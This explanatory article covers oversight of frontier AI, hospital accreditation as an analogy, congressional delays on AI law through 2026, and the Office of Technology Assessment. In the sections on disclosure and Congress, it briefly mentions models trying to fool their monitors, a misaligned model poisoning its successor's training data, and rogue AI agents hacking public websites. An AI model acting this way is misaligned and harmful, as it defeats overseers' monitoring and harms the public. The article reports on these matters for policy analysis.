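# Non-profit and public oversight of frontier AI, and why legislators struggle to keep up

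## What overseeing frontier AI means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time and the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and read contracts, whereas older systems did a single job. An oversight body is an organisation outside a developer's management that examines the developer's conduct and reports on or corrects it. It may be a government agency, a committee of legislators, a private auditor or a charity. People disagree about which of these can do the work and which the public has reason to trust.

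### The frontier and its builders

Any definition of frontier AI has to change as the best models improve. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of general tests. They chose capability because it bears more directly on risk than computing power or money spent. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, instead covers companies that trained, or began to train, models with a very large amount of computation, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had suggested a computing threshold as an initial filter for models that might prove dangerous. With a threshold, a company can work out before training starts whether the law applies to it. But computation is only a proxy for risk, and a more efficient training method could produce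 a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

In late 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI division is Google DeepMind. Allowing a one-year lag also includes developers that trail them by some months. It excludes a bank that uses another company's model on its customer-service page, since the bank has little control over the model's basic behavior.

Anyone can pay to use a released model and probe its answers, but outsiders mostly cannot find out how developers use models internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list facts that developers could disclose about the models their own staff use. These facts include the share of the company's computation that goes to internal models, whether those models run without human steering for seconds or for days, how many of the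 changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get the model to fool the systems that monitor it. They matter because developers use such models to help build the next ones, and a compromised or misaligned model could poison its successor's training data. SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify which facts to include.

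A reader of published test results usually cannot tell under what conditions the developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Outside evaluators with special access learn more, but according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), their access is inconsistent, they often cannot verify the information they get, and they have days rather than weeks to work. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because details of a safeguard can help people break it and details of a training run are worth money to a competitor. Publishing more is therefore not enough by itself. Someone the public has reason to believe must also examine the confidential information and report publicly on what they find.

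### Delegation from voters to overseers

Democracies deal with this kind of problem by delegating. Voters elect legislators, who pass tasks to agencies, which sometimes pass them on to private bodies. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a study of 17 West European countries, divides the chain of delegation into four stages: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants.

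Political scientists call whoever delegates a task the principal and whoever takes it on the agent. The principal cannot watch everything the agent does, because watching is expensive or impossible. Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* gives Congress and the bureaucracy as one example. The agent knows things the principal does not, and may use that knowledge for its own ends. Information can also be lost without bad faith, as each layer summarises for the layer above. Legislators who don't know what an agency is doing cannot judge whether to reward or punish it.

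Oversight of American hospitals shows the whole chain. Congress made the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency behind the main public health insurance programmes, responsible for checking that hospitals in those programmes meet health and safety conditions. CMS lets private accreditors do much of the inspecting, and has checked their work by sending state inspectors into accredited hospitals. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026) reports that in 42% of these repeat hospital inspections in fiscal year 2019, the state team found at least one serious deficiency that the accreditor had not cited. An inspection counts towards that figure even if the accreditor missed only one such deficiency, so the figure does not mean that accreditors overlook 42% of problems. Still, it is a large loss at a single link, and it came to light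 only because somebody paid for the repeat inspections. CMS suspended them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and its 2026 rule described them as still suspended.

Legislators don't have to do all the monitoring themselves. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators look for problems, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for citizens and interest groups to complain. Waiting for complaints takes little effort, and a badly run hospital will prompt many of them. This approach works less well for a model that nobody outside the company has used.

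Democratic accountability is the ability of voters, directly or through elected representatives, to learn what an overseer does and to correct, replace or abolish it. An unelected body can meet this standard. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems should hold governing authority, observes that delegation to central banks, courts and regulators works because the principal, the party that delegates, can monitor the agent, assess its performance and take the authority back. Those conditions start to fail once the agent understands the principal far better than the principal understands the agent. The agent in the paper is an AI system, but a legislature with few technical staff faces a milder version of the same problem when it oversees an expert regulator.

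Proposals for AI oversight divide largely over whether expertise or accountability is harder to come by. The Center for AI Policy, the campaign group that published *Democratizing AI Governance* (2024), wanted a federal agency under congressional oversight. It also sponsored a mobile billboard that read "Sam Altman is not Uncle Sam", referring to OpenAI's chief executive. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, partly to avoid depending entirely on governments for expertise and speed, though their plan includes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government would approve.

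### What "non-profit" settles

Many of the proposed overseers are non-profits, and people debating oversight give that label too much weight. A company may pay its surplus to its owners, while a non-profit has to keep it for the organisation's purposes. A non-profit can still charge high fees and take in more than it spends. For example, the largest American hospital accreditor, the Joint Commission, is a non-profit. Its *Form 990 (2022)*, a tax return that American non-profits file, lists about $184 million in revenue from accreditation against $137 million in expenses for that programme. There is nothing improper in this, but it shows that one can infer little about a body's finances from its non-profit status.

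Non-profit status is an even weaker sign of independence. A non-profit that depends on fees from the firms it inspects, or on a single donor, has a reason to please its funders. It may employ the best specialists in the field or none, and its board may choose its own successors without any say from voters. Self-regulatory organisations are usually non-profits that an industry founds to regulate itself. All these arrangements risk regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. The safeguards that Brundage and colleagues recommend therefore apply to both for-profit and non-profit auditors. They would have auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait out a cooling-off period before moving to or from the industry.

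### From advice to enforcement

"Oversight" can mean advising, setting standards, testing, licensing or enforcing, and these differ greatly in force. A pharmacist who warns a customer not to mix two medicines is advising, and the customer may ignore the warning. Setting standards means writing the rules by which others will judge. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, writes a safety code that covers hospital fire doors, and the 2012 edition binds American hospitals in public insurance programmes because the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services adopted it. A garage that measures a car's brakes at the annual inspection is testing. Licensing means requiring people to get permission before they act, as with a driving licence. A court that fines a speeding driver is enforcing.

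A body can hold one of these powers without the others. An evaluator that only tests AI models may find a dangerous capability but be unable to stop the company from releasing the model. An enforcer needs standards to enforce. Brundage and colleagues concede that the audits they propose also need meaningful standards to check against and strong incentives for companies to comply.

### Too early and too late

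In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People seldom know a technology's harms early enough to prevent them. At first, the technology is easy to change but its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are plain, businesses and customers depend on it and resist change. Collingridge advised preferring choices that people could easily reverse.

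Outcomes since then have been better than Collingridge's theory predicted. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on some forty years of risk management, notes that he relied mainly on nuclear power, pollution and the history of the car. Regulators limited car exhaust only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they succeeded because pollutants behave in familiar ways even when the engine is new. Nuclear plants and airliners fail in less predictable ways, but competent organisations run them at relatively few sites or to standard designs, with several layers of backup. The article counts late regulation as a success only where damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

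Frontier AI doesn't fit this record neatly. The article counts diffuse, weakly defined capabilities among the hardest cases, along with risks that depend on how people respond to a technology. A general-purpose model has both features. But a handful of companies control the most capable models, so regulators at least know which companies to oversee. That advantage shrinks once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then copy them.

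Another difficulty is the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, attributes the gap both to accelerating technology and to deadlocked legislatures, increasingly rigid regulations and slow courts. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under none. The business writer Larry Downes, quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018), argues that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". That is probably too simple, because oversight of older industries often began suddenly, after a disaster.

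Even so, ordinary rule-making is slow. In September 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on possible conflicts of interest among hospital accreditors. CMS asked for public comment in December 2018, proposed rules in February 2024 and issued them in June 2026, to take effect in June 2027. The process spans almost ten years, even though hospital inspection changes slowly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Faster law-making would ease the pacing problem but leave the dilemma in place, because lawmakers can write a rule quickly and still know too little about what they are regulating.

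### Five questions for a hospital accreditor

Five questions cover most of what matters about an oversight body: who appoints the overseers, who pays them, what they can see, what they can compel, and whom they answer to. The Joint Commission is a good test case because it is old, familiar, and neither clearly captured nor clearly independent. Its *Hospital Accreditation Fact Sheet* reports that it accredits about 3,800 hospitals, roughly 70% of US hospitals.

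The Joint Commission's board has 21 voting members. They include representatives of its five founding members, which are professional and trade associations such as the American Hospital Association and the American Medical Association, along with seven public or at-large members and the chief executive (The Joint Commission, 2024). This description mentions no government seat. CMS notes that most board members of accreditors have ties to facilities that their organisation accredits, and often run one.

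The hospitals pay their accreditors an annual subscription and a fee for each on-site inspection. A dissatisfied hospital can switch accreditors, which gives inspectors some reason to be lenient. Selling advice to hospitals adds to the temptation, and from June 2027 accreditors may not sell consulting to a hospital before its first inspection or in the twelve months before a repeat one. Even so, the inspections seem to have some value. The review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* covered 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five found none, and no study found overall harm. However, the studies linking accreditation to lower mortality came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish, and hospitals that comply well may already be better hospitals.

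Hospital inspectors have strong access. They must arrive unannounced at least once every 36 months, and The Joint Commission requires hospitals to hand over official records and reports from other licensing and reviewing bodies on request. Some accreditors had been giving hospitals up to an hour's notice or letting them name dates to avoid, and CMS has now written a stricter definition of "unannounced" into its regulations.

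The Joint Commission can grant or refuse accreditation. Accreditation is voluntary, since a hospital may choose a state inspection instead, but it has legal force because CMS treats a hospital accredited under an approved programme as meeting the federal conditions. CMS still decides whether to expel a hospital from the public programmes.

The Joint Commission answers to CMS as well. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission* (2025) renewed the Commission's approval until July 2030, after a review in which CMS watched the Commission's inspectors at work and the Commission revised some of its procedures. CMS must report to Congress every year on the accreditors it approves. A patient who thinks the inspectors are lax cannot vote out the Commission's board, but can complain to a member of Congress. That member can press CMS, and CMS can decline to renew the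 approval.

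## Why Congress has lagged behind AI, 2023–2026

Congress creates federal agencies, funds them and can abolish them, so Americans who distrust a federal overseer must ultimately turn to Congress. It has debated frontier AI since 2023 but, as of early December 2026, has passed no law requiring developers to test frontier models, report accidents or get permission before a release.

Some people say Congress has lagged because legislators know too little about AI, and others say legislators cannot use what experts already tell them. Others blame overlapping committees, AI companies' money, or disagreement among legislators. It matters which explanation is right, because an expert office could help legislators who lack knowledge but would do much less to resolve their disagreements.

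### From closed forums to stalled talks

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from company heads, researchers, union leaders and civil-rights campaigners behind closed doors. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to letting executives address senators in private. The forums led to a policy "roadmap" in May 2024, which left the committees to draft any bills.

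In February 2024, House leaders of both parties appointed a 24-member task force led by two California representatives, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat. In December 2024 it published 89 recommendations, advising Congress to proceed in small steps and rely mainly on the agencies that already oversaw each sector. The task force had no power to send a bill to the floor.

Congress then fought over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that clause in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since a president cannot repeal them. State legislators kept introducing AI bills. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* counts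 1,346 across 48 states in 2026.

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a nearly 270-page draft law on frontier models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden state laws for three years, and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Within a week, a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between compromising with Republicans and pursuing far more sweeping regulation.

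In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly of existential risks from the companies' products. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, demanded a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. The senators cited recent incidents in which swarms of rogue AI agents had hacked into public websites, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). But the House speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the election, and Trump called an AI takeover a hoax.

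Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, had been negotiating an AI safety bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, but the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). According to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

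In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and AI became an issue in their contest for Senate majority leader. John Hickenlooper (2026) of Colorado wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly". Van Hollen replied with a plan that included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, 2026). Both men proposed a new committee on AI. Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set up guardrails quickly in the Congress that convenes in January 2027 (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

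Until Congress acts, federal law applies to frontier AI mainly through statutes written for other purposes. Export controls restrict sales of advanced chips, and consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims about any product. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours, but it places no duties on model developers. The laws that specifically regulate frontier developers come from states, and include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A federal preemption clause could therefore remove most of the existing rules for these developers, even if Congress had put little in their place.

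### Nine models and no vote

Six months after Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, neither chamber had voted on it. During that period, three companies released nine models in the seven weeks ending on 18 November, and the House was in recess for most of those weeks. Google DeepMind released four of the models, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. Meta introduced two in its October announcement *Muse Wonder* (2026) and had added a cheaper third by 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November.

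The count somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some of the nine were cheaper versions of others and Congress would not need to rewrite a law on frontier developers for each new release. Delay is more harmful for the details of a law, such as which tests a developer must run.

Congress can also move faster than this. Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and the House gave it final approval in April 2025 by 409 votes to 2. The bill was short and almost nobody opposed it, yet it took ten months. At the same pace, the Obernolte–Trahan draft would reach a final vote in April 2027. It would also have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends in January.

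### What members and staff know

The usual evidence that Congress lacks expertise is a 2016 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-partisan group. It covered 184 senior staff, according to Roll Call's *Congress is broken and staff members know why* (2017). While 81% said it was very important for members and staff to have access to high-quality, non-partisan policy expertise within the legislative branch, only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. Good Authority's *Congress just doesn’t know enough to do its job well* compares that gap of 57 percentage points with a 54-point gap for the technology that members use. In *State of the Congress* (2017), Goldschmidt, who wrote the survey, challenged the common belief that Congress fails because it does not want to work, and suggested that it may lack the capacity.

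The gap may overstate dissatisfaction, because it includes staff who were fairly satisfied but not "very satisfied". Senior staff also have an interest in saying that Congress needs more support. The survey took place well before the current generation of AI, so it can only show a weakness that Congress already had when that technology arrived.

Staff numbers support the complaint that Congress lacks expertise. Tudor and Warner (2019), in *The Congressional Futures Office*, calculated that congressional committees lost 35% of their staff between 1985 and 2015, and that the House and Senate science committees lost 42%. The Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, shrank by 29%, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, by 41%. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, traces a shift of House staff from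 committees to members' personal offices. Committee staff can specialise, while an aide in a personal office may cover AI along with several unrelated subjects.

According to Nehls's *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, House staffing rose quickly in 2023 after Congress increased office budgets, but the budgets then stayed flat and staffing began to fall again in 2025. Offices have been hiring more interns while permanent entry-level jobs gradually disappear, so fewer people are learning the work for the long term.

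Low pay makes it hard for Congress to hire specialists. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* puts the pay of a legislative director, who runs a member's policy work, at about $122,700 a year, and that of a senior legislative assistant at about $91,200. AI companies can offer far more, plus stock. The *Congressional Capacity Brief*, which draws on surveys of nearly 800 staff in 2017 and 2019, describes congressional staff as overworked and underpaid, and attributes their lack of policy experience to "stunning levels of turnover". Awan (2026) testified to the House that each time someone leaves, an office loses expertise, some of its capacity to legislate and the time spent training a replacement. Better pay would not prevent all turnover because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, staff also lose their jobs abruptly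 when their member retires or is defeated.

Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that aides come to him saying little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI". His organisation runs courses for such aides, so he has a reason to stress their need for training, but his description fits the figures.

Some members, however, know the subject well. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Lieu has an undergraduate degree in computer science. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, enrolled in a master's course in machine learning in his seventies. He is now helping to found a House caucus on AI safety with the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). A caucus is an informal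 group and cannot send bills to the floor. These members are also only a few of the 535 in Congress, and Obernolte's draft did not reach a vote despite his training.

More experts would not have spared Congress from surprise either. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

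An expert office would probably have made better forecasts than legislators did, but still have underestimated AI progress. This is a reason to prefer laws that respond to test results as they come in over laws that rest on a forecast.

### Plenty of advice, little time to use it

In a study published by Harvard's Belfer Center in June 2019, Tudor and Warner argue that Congress lacks absorptive capacity, which is the ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it. They think this is the problem, rather than missing expertise. They interviewed more than 40 people, mostly current or former members of Congress or staff, but also academics, officials and technology executives. They also analysed figures on budgets, staffing and think tanks.

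Congress had no shortage of advice. In 2017 members and staff opened Congressional Research Service reports and other products more than 658,000 times. The country had over 1,800 think tanks, and Tudor and Warner estimate that more than half may produce material on science and technology. But Congress had fewer people to sort through it, and it had weakened the procedures that turn knowledge into law. The House held about 6,000 hearings a year in the 1970s and 2,000 in 2014. In the Congress of 2013–14, roughly 40% of major bills bypassed the committees, where members would normally question experts about them. When members did ask for technical analysis, they often wanted it to justify a position they had already taken.

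One legislative director told Tudor and Warner that he had spent time beyond his normal duties studying a technology that, as far as he knew, no other office was following. He hoped to make his member the person colleagues would consult about it, but he said the effort "took too much from me."

A second Belfer Center study, *Building a 21st Century Congress*, reached a similar view after consulting over 140 people, including former members, staff, scientists and lobbyists. It attributes the problem mainly to a gap between the information Congress receives and what it can absorb. The study also considered political gridlock as an explanation and found it "a bit hollow".

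Both studies dismissed gridlock too quickly. Neither compared technical subjects on which Congress legislated with those on which it did not, so it is hard to tell whether capacity made the difference. Both also recommended a new support office that many of the people they consulted would have used. The distinction between expertise and absorptive capacity is less clear than it sounds, since Tudor and Warner count staff cuts as a loss of absorptive capacity.

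Still, the idea is useful because it predicts that sending Congress more reports will achieve little if aides have no time to read them. The House task force fits only part of the theory. Its members absorbed enough evidence to agree on 89 recommendations, so the trouble came at the last step, when Congress had to apply them.

### Overlapping committees

AI policy involves chips, consumer protection, copyright, energy and defence, which different congressional committees oversee. Several chairs can therefore slow a broad bill, and none is clearly responsible for passing one. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico has argued that Congress needs a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy, as Keith reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026).

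Turf disputes between committees probably explain some of the delay, but not the main failure of 2026. Cruz chaired the committee that would have taken up his bill, and he told Everett and Gold that it could not go ahead because "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement". Party leaders also bypass committees on major bills often enough that a turf dispute need not stop a bill they want passed.

### The companies' money

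Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, by Transformer's count. Meta and Google lobby on much besides AI, so their totals overstate their spending on AI. Staff shortages in Congress also make lobbying more effective. An aide with no independent expert to ask may go to a company briefing, where the presenter knows the subject well and has a stake in the outcome.

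Campaign money is newer. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. In the 2026 cycle, they put $79 million of AI money into 68 House and Senate races, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic backs the rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

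The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $21.3 million on a single Democratic primary in New York, according to an analysis of election filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, who also lost. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

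Such results suggest that the money bought few seats, though they are weaker evidence about its influence on people already in office. The strategy, which comes from the cryptocurrency industry, is to build up a large fund and use it to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties. Legislators may avoid opposing such a fund even if it never spends money in their districts. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, thinks the industry has already won. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote in a post that Newsweek quoted.

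The dates suggest that industry money was not the main cause of the delay. By the time Leading the Future started in August 2025, Congress had already spent two years on AI without passing a frontier law, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a clause that much of the industry wanted. Lobbying could have had an effect earlier, but by 2026 companies were paying for campaigns on both sides, which makes it harder to blame their money for the absence of any law.

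### Disagreement that experts cannot settle

Democrats generally favour heavier regulation than Republicans, but legislators are "all over the map" even within their parties (Touchberry, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, 2026). Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, while Johnson warns against smothering American innovation. Experts could narrow some factual disputes, such as how much a model helps a hacker, but they cannot tell Congress how much economic growth to risk for safety, or whether California should set rules for models used nationwide.

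Legislators also have reasons to wait. Voting on a contested bill makes enemies, and legislators are rarely blamed for delay before a disaster happens. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but such general agreement does not help a senator choose between the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and a national pause. Solender observes that Congress now unites across party lines mostly after crises, as it did after the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

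The elections changed who controls the agenda, but neither party can legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat agreed. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the administration prefers light regulation and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which in a full Senate means 67 votes, including at least eleven Republicans. Londono sees this situation as a chance for modest regulation that both sides can accept, but it could just as easily produce two more years of stalemate.

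The best evidence that disagreement is the main cause comes from the technical laws Congress has passed. In 2022, many members of both parties voted for a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research. Few of them can have understood chip manufacturing in any depth, but they agreed that the country should make more chips. Cruz and Klobuchar steered the Take It Down Act through a Congress with the same shortage of technical staff, then failed to agree with each other on AI safety, though they presumably knew no less about AI by then.

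Expertise seems to matter more for whether a law works than for whether it passes. In 2009 Congress set aside $30 billion in incentives for hospitals and doctors to digitise their patient records. By 2014 three-quarters of hospitals had a basic electronic system, eight times the share in 2008. But the law did not prioritise making the systems compatible, Tudor and Warner note, and six years after it passed, fewer than a quarter of hospitals had both received records from elsewhere and integrated them into their own. A technical adviser with time to read the bill might have caught the omission before the vote.

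## The Office of Technology Assessment and its successors

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave Congress its own technical advisers from 1974 to 1995. Technology assessment is the structured, non-partisan study, for legislators, of a technology's likely effects and the policy options it raises. OTA did good work by most accounts, including those of some people who wanted to close it. People who want Congress to have its own AI experts often take OTA as their model, and some want to revive it.

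### How OTA worked

In the 1960s Congress got much of its technical advice from the executive branch, whose agencies wanted money for their own projects. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its budget. In the 1972 debate on the act that created the office, Representative Chuck Mosher said that legislators were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Opponents replied that Congress could save money by giving the work to its existing support agencies.

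The act placed OTA under a board whose voting members were six senators and six representatives. Each party held half the seats from each chamber, so neither could win a vote without help from the other. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board set the office's policies and appointed a director for up to six years, whom it could dismiss early.

A study usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting it. Ordinary members of Congress could not, but OTA still received far more requests than it could handle. For each study, the staff hired outside specialists, convened an advisory panel of experts and interested groups, and sent drafts to outside reviewers. OTA alone was responsible for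 the final text. The report went to the committee and, unless it contained secrets, to the public.

OTA's reports set out the case for and against several policies without recommending one. This suited legislators, according to Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, because many of them "do not want to be told what to do" and would rather have a trustworthy account of their choices. By contrast, the National Academies, the private scientific bodies that also advise the government, generally seek a consensus recommendation.

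OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers, case studies and other documents. At its peak it had around 140 permanent employees, or about 200 people including contractors, and a budget of $22 million (Graves and Schuman, *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, 2020). A full assessment took 18 months on average and could run to hundreds of pages.

### The lie-detector report of 1983

A polygraph, or lie detector, records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating during questioning. No known bodily response is unique to lying, so an examiner must infer deception from the pattern of responses. In February 1983 Jack Brooks, the Democratic chairman of the House Committee on Government Operations, and Frank Horton, its senior Republican, asked OTA to review the scientific evidence on whether the test worked.

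In March President Reagan told agencies to change their rules so that they could require employees to take polygraph tests during leak investigations and penalise those who refused. The Defense Department also planned to use the tests to screen people before they got access to highly classified information, and at irregular intervals afterwards. In July Brooks secured an amendment that barred the department from adopting its new rules before 15 April 1984.

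OTA brought in a Boston University psychologist, Leonard Saxe, as lead author. The twelve-member advisory panel included the president of a polygraph firm, a trade-union official, and two psychologists known for opposing views of the test, David Lykken and David Raskin. More than 40 other people supplied information, advised or reviewed drafts, including employees of the FBI and the National Security Agency. OTA published the report, *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*, in November 1983, nine months after the request.

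OTA concluded that no single figure could describe the polygraph's accuracy, because examiners used it in such different ways. In 24 acceptable studies, nearly all of them about specific criminal incidents, the test correctly identified between 35% and 100% of guilty people. It did better than chance but made significant errors. OTA found only four studies of employee screening. All four had serious flaws, and none tested whether screening worked for the purposes the administration proposed.

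OTA also explained why screening would produce false accusations even with a very good test. If one employee in 1,000 is doing something forbidden and the test is right 99% of the time, it will probably catch the guilty person, but it will also flag about ten of the 999 innocent ones. Ten of the eleven employees who fail would then be innocent. The problem is much smaller in a criminal investigation, because the police have usually narrowed the field to a few suspects before anyone takes the test.

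John Gibbons, OTA's director, presented the findings at a hearing in October, before the report came out. In *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983), the committee relied heavily on OTA's work and urged the administration to drop the plans. Five Republicans, including Horton, wrote separately that OTA's evidence had persuaded them that coerced or unfocused testing was of "highly dubious value". Six other Republicans dissented. They pointed out that the test detected deception better than chance, and argued that a method good enough for the CIA was good enough for other agencies that handled secrets. The administration suspended its plans early in 1984.

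Five years after the report, Congress passed the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, which stopped most private employers from using lie detectors. The House approved the final version 251 to 120, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *House OKs Limits on Lie Detector Tests*. OTA had estimated that Americans took two million polygraph tests in 1987 and that private employers gave 90% of them. Cross (1989) wrote in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* that the law eliminated 85% of tests. But the law exempted federal, state and local governments, so it did not cover the government screening that OTA had examined in 1983.

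Legislators sometimes used OTA's work carelessly. During the Senate debate, Edward Kennedy cited an OTA study to claim that polygraph examiners were wrong 25% of the time, according to the *Los Angeles Times*'s *Senate Votes Ban on Polygraph Tests for Job Applicants*. OTA had rejected any such overall figure in its 1983 report.

It is hard to say how much OTA changed the outcome. Brooks's committee had already concluded in 1965 and 1976 that polygraphs lacked scientific support, so its majority probably needed little persuading. The five Republicans who sided with OTA against their own president are better evidence of influence. The case was also easy for OTA because both parties had asked for the study and the question was narrow. OTA left privacy, ethics and constitutional rights to the legislators.

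### Why Congress closed it

In 1994 Republicans won control of the House for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut wasteful spending and a third of committee staff. Their new speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to close a congressional agency to give Republicans moral authority for deeper cuts elsewhere. OTA cost less than 1% of the legislative budget and mainly served committees, so few members had a strong reason to defend it.

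Critics said OTA was slow. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that too many reports came "well after the decisions had been made". Defenders answered that OTA's staff also testified, briefed members and wrote shorter papers. In the lie-detector case, the committee got its answer in time, partly because Brooks had persuaded Congress to delay the Pentagon's rules.

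Critics also thought OTA duplicated other agencies. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the bill that ended OTA's funding, praised its professionals but said that the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could do the same work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* notes that opponents had made similar arguments before OTA existed. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican on OTA's board, replied that 58% of its staff held doctorates, compared with 4% at the GAO, which had an auditor's habits. Later events mostly support Grassley. Within seven years Congress was paying the GAO to learn technology assessment, which would have been unnecessary if the GAO had already been doing it.

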